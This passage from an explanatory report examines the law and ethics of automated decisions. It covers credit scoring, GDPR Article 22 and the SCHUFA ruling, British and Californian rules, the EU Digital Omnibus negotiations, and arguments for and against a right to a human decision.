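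Being heard also usually requires people to give up some privacy. The bank can weigh the hospital stay only if the applicant sends it a medical document that it would otherwise never have seen. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a related "autonomy paradox". A lender can tell refused applicants which changes would have produced a different result, but it does not know how those changes would affect the rest of their lives, so it has to collect more information about them to give suitable advice. Because privacy is part of autonomy, collecting this information to support people's autonomy also reduces it. Disclosing more can still be worthwhile, for example for someone who finds the full model overwhelming and prefers a short, tailored answer.

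Letting the applicant choose whether to send the letter helps, although the choice is not very free if they are certain to be refused otherwise. A score that responds to more of a person's conduct also doesn't necessarily leave them better off. If lenders scored people's public friendships, applicants could improve their results in a new way, but they would also have a reason to drop or hide their friends. Recourse, the ability to change a system's output by one's own actions, is therefore only a partial measure of agency.

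### Why regulation turned to fairness and privacy

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fairness textbook, later became sceptical of the field. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) returns to the best-known study of COMPAS, in which the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. The debate that followed was mostly about this disparity. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just without it. Detaining people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and scores that are hard to understand and challenge may deprive any defendant of procedural protection. The thought experiment has the same form as the bottom row of the table.

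Narayanan, writing mainly about the United States, offers several explanations for the dominance of fairness. Computer scientists could turn it into a clean mathematical problem, and legal scholars could apply existing discrimination law. Journalists found that discrimination angered readers in a way that the lack of an appeal did not. Companies could accept it because they could audit a product for bias and adjust it without giving up any power over the people it judged. These are one participant's broad generalisations about a movement, but they fit Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's observation that firms find it relatively easy to reach parity between groups without showing that they should be automating the decision at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes the stronger claim that discussing fairness before legitimacy tacitly endorses the decision-maker's power.

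The focus on discrimination has left some of the worst failures without a remedy. Narayanan gives the example of the Netherlands, where officials used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal eventually brought down the government. Narayanan traces this and similar cases to a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals.

Concerns about agency have also been treated as part of privacy. *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2022) reviews European policy documents, including a 2020 report on AI by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. In that report, the agency proposed that people should be able to contest decisions that use AI, which would strengthen their autonomy, but it mentioned autonomy explicitly only in the section on private life and data protection.

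Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also think the vagueness of autonomy is a problem, because "technologists cannot work with uncertain terms". Autonomy has no accepted mathematical definition, whereas non-discrimination has at least three. Independence requires equal approval rates across groups, separation requires equal error rates, and sufficiency requires that the same score carry the same risk in every group. A year later, in *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues (2023) still found that autonomy "remains a theoretical concept" for people who build these systems.

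But fairness has no agreed measure either, because the three definitions of non-discrimination generally exclude one another, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. Still, an auditor can calculate any of the three from a table of past decisions and outcomes, which wouldn't show what the bank would have done if the applicant had objected. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues suggest a practical definition of autonomy, under which people must be well informed and able to decide freely, with a chance to speak and to act accordingly. Auditors could test part of this by sending a bank the same file with and without a discharge letter and checking whether the answer ever changed. If it never did, they would still have to find out whether the letters were irrelevant or nobody had read them, but that is no harder than deciding whether a disparity between groups has a good explanation. The lack of a measure for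 agency may therefore be as much a result of neglect as a cause of it.

In Europe, data protection law now provides much of the legal protection for people's say in automated decisions. Rubel and colleagues argue that respect for agency can justify the rights to see and correct one's data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Neither right would change the result for the applicant in the bottom row, whose data were accurate from the start. The GDPR's limit on fully automated decisions is the part most likely to help them.

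## Legal limits on decisions made by machines alone

Legislators have limited solely automated decisions in three main ways. The EU prohibits them with exceptions, the UK now permits them if the organisation provides safeguards, and California lets people opt out of some of them. The car-loan applicant who scored 190 after missing payments in hospital could receive the same refusal in all three places, but what they can do about it and when would differ.

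### From a French ban to Article 22

The EU's rule descends from a French data protection law of January 1978. The law grew out of an outcry in 1974, when *Le Monde* reported that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. Article 2 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of them. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

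The rule for private firms had no exceptions, so a French bank probably could not have let a computer decline the car loan on its own. The rule for courts was stricter. A French judge could not have based a sentence even partly on scores like those COMPAS produced for Eric Loomis.

The European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. It justified the idea in terms of agency, explaining that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that an institution that decides solely on a person's "data shadow" takes away their capacity to influence the result.

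The 1995 directive was milder than the French law. Article 15 gave everyone the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. But a company could automate decisions about a contract if it granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view. A bank could therefore accept customers automatically without safeguards, and could also refuse them automatically if it let them respond. National laws could authorise other automated decisions.

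Article 15 did little to restrain credit scoring. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a woman who wanted to know how the credit bureau SCHUFA calculated her score. Her car finance had at first fallen through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. The court held that the German version of the rule applied only if a lender acted on the score without examining the case further, not if the score merely informed an employee's decision.

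The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers any solely automated decision with significant effects, whether or not the software evaluates the person. It also allows such decisions for a contract only where they are "necessary", adds an exception for explicit consent, and gives people a right to human intervention.

### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a car loan is clearly a decision, and so is approving one, because the article isn't limited to bad outcomes. However, a customer who gets a loan within seconds rarely has reason to object.

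Whether a decision is solely automated depends on the lender's procedure. On Equifax's teaching scorecard, the lender declines a score of 190 automatically but refers a score of 240 to a member of staff. Article 22 doesn't apply to the referred applicant, provided the employee does more than approve the score. Somewhat oddly, the applicant the lender nearly accepted gets human review without asking, while the one with the worse score has to request it.

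Some effects are legal, such as losing a state benefit or being turned away at a border. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, even though a refusal doesn't change the applicant's legal position, since nobody has a right to a loan. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, advised looking at how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. On this view most targeted advertising does not qualify, but the regulators thought it could if, for example, a company regularly showed adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

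In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reviews later decisions by national courts and regulators and argues that an automated decision is significant enough only if it changes a person's standing within a system, for example because they are flagged, ranked lower or penalised. Not being selected on one occasion is not enough. An online marketplace has not made a significant decision about a seller if it doesn't show their listing to one particular buyer, but it probably has if it pushes their account down every search for months. Mike also argues that several automated steps can together trigger Article 22, even if none would do so alone. This could matter for a bank where a language model summarises an applicant's payslips, a bureau supplies the score and a fixed rule compares the score with a threshold.

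If all these conditions hold, the bank needs an exception, such as the one for decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and an organisation. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so automation does not qualify if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But it accepted that routine human involvement can be impractical when the volume is very large. A bank with thousands of online applications a day would therefore have a much better case than a lender with ten, even if both used the same scorecard.

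Explicit consent is another exception, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. An applicant who must accept an automated decision or go without a loan has hardly any choice. Consent is more convincing if the bank also offers a slower decision by an employee, because applicants can then opt in to the automated one.

The remaining exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, for example in detecting tax fraud. It matters most in people's dealings with the state. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, Article 22 instead leaves it to that law to set suitable safeguards. A benefit claimant's ability to challenge an automated decision may therefore depend on how carefully a national parliament drafted the legislation.

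All of these safeguards apply after the decision. The bank may refuse the applicant at 190 without anybody looking at the file, as long as it has a valid exception and a person will reconsider on request. Before the decision, Article 22 requires the bank to justify using automation at all.

### When a score is itself the decision

Before 2023, the division of work between the credit bureau and the bank left a gap. The bureau could say that it made no decisions, while the bank made the decision without knowing how the bureau had calculated the score.

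The EU's Court of Justice addressed this gap in December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself fall under Article 22.

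The Court held that calculating a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. As for the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have no effective way to find out about the calculation that had decided their case.

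The ruling also settled a long dispute about whether Article 22 applies only when a person invokes it. Some scholars thought it did, because the article uses the word "right". Others, including the Working Party, read it as a prohibition that binds organisations from the start, and the Court agreed with them. As Mike points out, the other reading would have placed the burden on the people least able to carry it, who would have had to learn that software had decided their case and then object. The prohibition protects the loan applicant even if they have never heard of Article 22, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a complaint.

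The ruling's practical benefit to applicants is less clear. The bureau's duties now depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score may be a decision when one lender declines everyone under 230, and only information when another has staff read every file. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regard its scores as important but not solely decisive. However, the Court's test was whether a lender draws strongly on a score, which it can do without relying on the score alone. Someone still has to prove how each lender uses the score, and a rejected applicant is badly placed to do so.

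A bureau whose score counts as a decision needs its own exception to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions. The bureau has no contract with the applicant, but it can arguably rely on the applicant's loan contract with the bank, because the GDPR refers to a contract with "a" controller. Germany had a statute on the use of credit scores, but the Court expressed serious doubts that it met the GDPR's requirements and left the Wiesbaden court to decide. The ruling therefore made the bureau answerable for the score alongside the bank, but did not ban credit scoring.

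### Britain's permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, with effect from 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B restricts certain decisions, mainly those that use sensitive data. Article 22C lists the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add details.

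British law no longer generally prohibits solely automated decisions that use ordinary personal data. A bank still needs a lawful basis for using an applicant's data, but it doesn't have to show that automation is necessary or that the applicant agreed to it. However, an organisation may not base solely automated decisions on the new category of "recognised" legitimate interests, a list of purposes such as preventing crime for which it doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of the person.

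The safeguards must give the applicant information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention from the bank and contest the refusal. An applicant in the EU has largely the same rights where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, so the reform changed little for this applicant. The difference is bigger where the organisation would have struggled to find an exception. One of the ICO's examples is an insurer that sets a driver's premium from the tone of their social media posts. An EU regulator could forbid this if reading the posts by machine is not necessary for a car insurance contract. A British regulator would have to object on other grounds, such as fairness, because the driver's right to a human review does not make the practice unlawful.

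Sensitive data include information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Software still may not make a significant decision alone if the decision uses such data even in part, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation processing. The second is that a contract or law makes the decision necessary or authorised and there is also a substantial public interest. An ordinary car loan is very unlikely to meet the public interest requirement.

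The applicant's discharge letter is health data, so under this rule the bank would need the applicant's explicit consent before its software could take the letter into account. On the Act's wording, that consent would have to cover the bureau's file as well as the letter. It would be easier to have an employee read the letter, as the applicant wants, but easier still not to accept letters at all. The rule is intended to protect people's most private information, but it could give a bank a reason not to consider what they send. The problem isn't peculiar to Britain, because Article 22 in the EU contains a similar rule with the same two grounds, explicit consent and substantial public interest.

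With the approval of both Houses of Parliament, ministers may make regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful and which decisions count as similarly significant. They may add to the safeguards but may not amend the article that contains them. Even so, the safeguards would not apply to a kind of decision if regulations declared that it was not significant, or that the human review it received was meaningful. The same power could also extend protection to decisions whose status is now in doubt.

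The Act is looser for the police and intelligence services. Decisions by law enforcement bodies count as significant only if the effect is adverse. These bodies may also withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may then never know there was anything to contest. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently fall outside this definition even if nobody ever used that opportunity, whereas a bank must show meaningful human involvement.

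### California's opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies lending or other financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Earlier drafts also covered insurance, but the agency removed it. The rules do not cover government bodies, because the state's privacy law applies only to businesses above a certain size.

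A business must tell people in advance that it intends to use the software and let them opt out. If someone opts out, the business must decide their case another way. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can interpret the software's output, will consider information they supply, and has the authority to overturn the decision.

The car loan applicant already knows that their record looks bad for an unusual reason, so they would benefit from opting out before applying and having an employee review the file from the start. Someone whose file contains an error they have never seen would have no reason to opt out, and would need an appeal after being refused. California lets the business choose which of these two remedies to provide. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because only some of the people the software refuses will use it, and the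 business can automate everything else.

A real Californian with the same file might get neither, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs what financial institutions do with customer data, and most uses of credit reports covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. A bank that refuses a car loan because of a bureau's score is likely to fall under both. Lending is the first item on the list of significant decisions, but the opt-out may cover very little of it. Landlords who buy tenant-screening reports are in much the same position. The table below ignores these exemptions to compare the designs.

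| The applicant who scored 190 | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software alone refuse the loan? | Only if this is necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, unless the applicant has opted out |
| Can the applicant prevent this beforehand? | Only by refusing consent, if the bank relies on consent | No | Yes, unless the bank offers a human appeal |
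| What can the applicant do afterwards? | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the refusal | The same, with information about the decision | Appeal to a person, if the bank has chosen to offer this |
| May software alone take the discharge letter into account? | With explicit consent | With explicit consent covering all the data used | No comparable restriction |

If an applicant does nothing, the refusal stands under all three designs, and nobody has read the file. The EU's prohibition is the only one under which the bank may still have broken the law, because it needed an exception before it started using the software.

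### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package's separate amendments to the AI Act became law in 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that an organisation may take such decisions only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. Logically, the two versions forbid the same things. The wording could still matter in doubtful cases, because the Court derived its prohibition from the old text, and a court might read the exceptions more generously if they were written as a list of permissions rather than as exceptions to a right.

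The more important change in the Commission's text was that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". It would no longer count against the bank that an employee could have made the loan decision.

The GDPR allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and there is a decent argument that automation can be necessary even when a person could make the decision. A person can always decide on a loan application, though more slowly and at greater cost. If that possibility alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would never apply, which the legislature can't have intended. Under the regulators' guidelines, it mattered whether the alternative was effective, and allowance was made for very large volumes. But the Court of Justice has been strict about necessity elsewhere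 in the GDPR. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that using data is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative.

If automated systems no longer have to be compared with human decisions, the requirement that they be "necessary" has little effect. The proposal's preamble would have an organisation choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. A bank might then have to use a scorecard with twelve criteria rather than one with 250, if both predict equally well. That protects the applicant's privacy, but it doesn't help someone who wants a person to look at their case.

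The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor delivered a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Their main public objection was to a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. The proposal then went through the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate (unrelated to the Council of Europe). Cyprus chaired the talks until the end of June, and Ireland took over in July.

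The first draft under the Cypriot chair, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed it because it appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. In April the chair explained its second draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). As several member states had demanded, this draft kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions and preserved its character as a right. The chair kept the Commission's point about human alternatives by putting it in recital 38, part of the preamble, as a clarification to make the contract exception easier to apply.

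Under the recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026, draft of 21 May), the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but don't create rules, so a court could still interpret "necessary" more strictly. A bank's lawyers would certainly quote the recital, though, and the court would have to explain why it was departing from the legislature's stated view.

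The compromise formally kept the prohibition but weakened it considerably where a contract is involved. Under this recital, the car-loan applicant would keep the rights to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the refusal, but would probably lose the argument that the bank should not have automated the decision. For loans and insurance, the EU's rule would then work rather like Britain's. The prohibition would keep more of its force where there is no contract, for instance when an organisation scores people who have never dealt with it.

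The recital and the article went through the next round unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June. The chair produced five drafts between January and June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). That document sought approval from the member states' ambassadors for a mandate to negotiate with the European Parliament. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the item was taken off the agenda before the ambassadors could vote, which left the matter to the Irish presidency.

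The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. It is unclear whether that position kept the May wording on automated decisions. The GDPR sections of two summaries, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), cover the definition of personal data, excessive requests, scientific research and the deadline for reporting data breaches, but not Article 22. This suggests that there was no dramatic change, though a summary could easily omit a one-sentence clarification in a recital. Other parts of the text did change after June, so the wording on automated decisions may have changed too. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), the Cypriot chair moved a clause on using personal data for AI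 into the preamble in May, and the Irish chair moved it back into the articles in September.

The October vote was not unanimous. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German site Netzpolitik, lists Germany, Austria and Estonia as voting against. Among other things, Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) counts Germany among the supporters. None of the reported objections was about Article 22.

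Talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl expects this in February 2027. The Paypers, drawing on the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser rules, that the centre-left has so far defended the existing ones, and that far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. The centre-right would need allies on one side or the other, and its position on automated decisions may well depend on what it has to concede to secure the clauses on AI and personal data, which have attracted far more attention. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its 2016 form, and a European bank that lets software refuse loans under the contract exception still has to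 explain why an employee could not have decided.

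## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision entitles people to have a person, not software alone, decide important matters in their lives. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known example. Legislators have spent more effort specifying when the right applies than explaining why people should have it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely or justified it clearly.

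Some human involvement is unavoidable, because people choose the data, the points and the pass mark. Huq therefore interprets the right as requiring a person to look at the case after the software has classified it. On this reading, the fact that people designed the scorecard does not satisfy the right of the car-loan applicant who scored 190.

### The argument from accuracy

The most practical argument is that people catch exceptions.

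1. Software decides from the facts that its designers chose to include.
2. Some cases turn on a fact that the designers left out or that the records get wrong.
3. A person who reviews such decisions will correct more mistakes than they introduce.
4. People are entitled to a procedure that reduces mistakes in important decisions about them.
5. They are therefore entitled to have a person review those decisions.

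Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious employee looked into the result.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. Something similar may have happened in US federal courts after 2005, when the Supreme Court let judges depart from previously binding sentencing guidelines. Disparities between judges almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Disparity isn't the same as error, but if the same conduct gets a harsh sentence from one judge and a lenient one from another, at least one of them is probably wrong.

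The best reply is that a reviewer helps a great deal when the software is bad. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody answered, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still far too high. In a settlement, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

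Solove and Matsumi (2024) question the comparison of human and software error rates. They argue that software relies too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If a judge decides what a defendant deserves and the software predicts only how likely the defendant is to reoffend, a lower error rate in that prediction doesn't show that the software is better at the judge's task.

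### The argument from dignity

Many Europeans defend the right on the ground that an organisation should not handle a person as an object.

1. An organisation must treat the people it makes decisions about as persons.
2. Software that decides something important about someone from their data treats them as an object.
3. A human decision-maker treats them as a person.
4. People are therefore entitled to a human decision on important matters.

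Huq disputes premise 3. In a busy benefits office or criminal court, an official may rank a person in minutes, air their failings in public and dislike them for no good reason. A machine at least doesn't show contempt. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reportedly find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same about an automated application. Huq also distrusts the word "dignity", which Schopenhauer called "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists" and which the US Supreme Court has used in five senses.

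The reply is to narrow premise 3. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the dignity argument, in which a human touch makes a decision more humane in itself, from a weaker version, in which the human matters because of what they do, which might include considering the circumstances or letting the affected person contest the result. In the weaker version, premise 3 applies only to a decision-maker who listens and can change the outcome. Huq's brusque official doesn't meet that condition, so the example no longer counts against the argument. But the condition has little to do with being human, and a machine that listened might meet it too.

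### The argument from role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God".

1. In a democracy, judging citizens should be a form of self-rule.
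2. It is self-rule only if those who judge could find themselves judged in the same way.
3. Software cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
4. People must therefore make these judgements.

They add, for science-fiction enthusiasts, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

Premise 2 is open to challenge. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility as long as the judges are human, but argues that this is only because role-reversibility serves further ends. AI judges may be able to achieve those ends without it. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept for themselves, a legislature might achieve this by limiting what the software can impose.

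Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes room for it, and that no software could provide it even in principle. Huq had already considered mercy and thought it a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. That seems correct as far as it goes. A society may have good reason to keep judges capable of mercy, but it doesn't follow that any particular defendant can demand it.

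The argument is also weaker outside the courtroom. A bank employee may well apply for a car loan, so the roles are in a sense reversible, but a bank deciding whom to lend to is not a community governing itself. The argument fits benefits offices better, though many officials who decide claims have little reason to expect ever to make one.

### The argument from responsibility

The remaining argument is that somebody must answer for the decision.

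1. When a decision seriously affects a person, somebody must be able to explain it, accept blame for it and put it right.
2. Software can do none of this.
3. If a person takes the decision, that person can.
4. A person must therefore take such decisions.

Premise 3 is open to challenge because the person may have had no real power over the result. Crootof and colleagues discuss the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering by accident. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system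 on its destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly take responsibility for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it, as when a doctor weighs a program's recommendation. The argument then holds only where these conditions are met. An employee who approves several hundred refusals a day would not meet them, and the person best placed to answer for the refusals may be the executive who chose the pass mark. Premise 1 requires that somebody be answerable, which a bank can arrange without having a person decide every case.

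### Whether people want a human decision

If people strongly prefer human decisions, that might be a reason to offer them, whatever the merits of the four arguments. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people regarded a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. However, who or what decided mattered far less than whether the organisation had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. People might therefore see a loan refusal based on a credit bureau's file as illegitimate even if a person made the decision.

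Research on courts has found a similar preference. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which a majority of American patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey is weak evidence for a right to a human decision, because virtual care can include video calls with human doctors.

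People may give up a lot of accuracy for this preference. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city returned to human judgement under pressure from residents, although people found defective pipes far less often. Similarly, Sele and Chugunova (2024) report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that including a human increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made it less accurate. Adding a human reviewer might therefore make a system more acceptable but less accurate, which suits the deployer better than the affected person.

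Preferences can also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests the public may in time call for government decisions by AI. Huq thinks the wish for a human decision-maker may be a contingent habit, and that our children may find ordinary what we find dehumanising. Most of these findings date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe people who now consult a chatbot every day. They also measure what people find acceptable, whereas agency concerns what people can do about a decision.

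### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq considers American government decisions, mainly in welfare and criminal justice, and concludes that none of the usual arguments supports a general right to a human decision. The central objection is that review can be "undue process", because every safeguard has drawbacks and one that increases the total number of mistakes harms the people it is meant to protect.

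A deployer could limit review to people whom the software has refused, perhaps only those just below the threshold. Huq doubts that even this would help. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and the reviewer cannot easily tell the weak appeals from those of people with a good case, such as Catherine Taylor. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a short version of the argument in Psyche, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against grades that their children deserved.

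Whether appeals to a human reduce mistakes depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer judges them, and a legislature can't know either in advance. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 appeal, along with 160 people whom the software refused correctly. If the reviewer approves 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, they correct 30 mistakes and make 40 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 110. If they approve only 10% of the second group, they make 16 new mistakes and the total falls to 86. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious. Huq points out that undeserved successes have victims too, such as a needier claimant who misses out on a benefit.

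Another of Huq's objections is central to the loan case. If a law or policy lists the facts that count, any other fact makes no difference. A driver who exceeds a 50-mile-per-hour limit has still broken the law even if the road was empty. If the rule leaves out something relevant, Huq thinks the deployer should correct the software for everyone, because correcting cases one at a time can delay that broader fix.

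Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. Huq leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require beyond that, and calls the proposal tentative. The right would entitle Taylor to a sound system, but a mistake in her case alone would not prove that the system was unsound. Criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty.

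A right to a well-calibrated decision would probably serve many people better than a tired reviewer does. But it offers nothing to a loan applicant whose bank already uses lawful data and an accurate score and treats groups equally, because that applicant has already received such a decision. Huq answers that the law seldom protects participation for its own sake. Even the American right to counsel mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for them. This is a fair point about personal participation, but a lawyer still puts the defendant's case to somebody who can act on it, and the loan applicant has no way to do that. If the applicant objects that the bank's rule excludes their hospital stay, citing the rule doesn't answer the objection.

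### If machines made fewer mistakes than people

Software may already make some predictions better than people do. One study that Huq cites estimated that, among defendants released after a domestic violence arraignment, machine-led decisions would cut the share who reoffended from 20% to 10%. If software did better in every kind of case, including exceptional ones, some arguments for the right would be weakened more than others.

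| Argument | Whose agency it concerns | If machines were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The affected person's, but only as a source of facts | Lapses |
| Dignity, strong version (a human touch matters in itself) | Nobody's | Stands |
| Dignity, weaker version (someone must listen) | The affected person's | Stands, though software might do the listening |
| Role-reversibility | The public's | Stands |
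| Responsibility | The affected person's, who needs someone to hold to account | Stands, though this need not be a reviewer |

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue for keeping some judgements for people even if machines became better in every measurable respect. The accuracy argument has already weakened, because it partly relied on software being unable to consider anything its designers hadn't listed. A language model can consider unlisted details in a document such as a discharge letter.

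If the bank used such a model and let it reverse a refusal, the applicant would have more influence than they would over a clerk with orders to decline everyone under 230. So the weaker dignity argument, the one closest to agency, doesn't strictly require a human, but it does require that the applicant can reach whoever or whatever can change the result. An applicant who argues that the bank should not hold illness against anyone would need to reach the people who set the policy, because neither the model nor the clerk can do much about it.

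### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof and colleagues object to the way legislators add people to automated systems. They take no position on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with one another. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator notices that software is rigid and people are flexible, and assumes that combining them will be both flexible and fast. The combination may instead be slow and biased, because the person and the software affect each other's work.

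They also identify nine roles the person could play, and find that legislators rarely say which they intend. The person may correct mistakes, take over or stop the system when it fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear liability. The person may also serve as proof that something has been done, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system.

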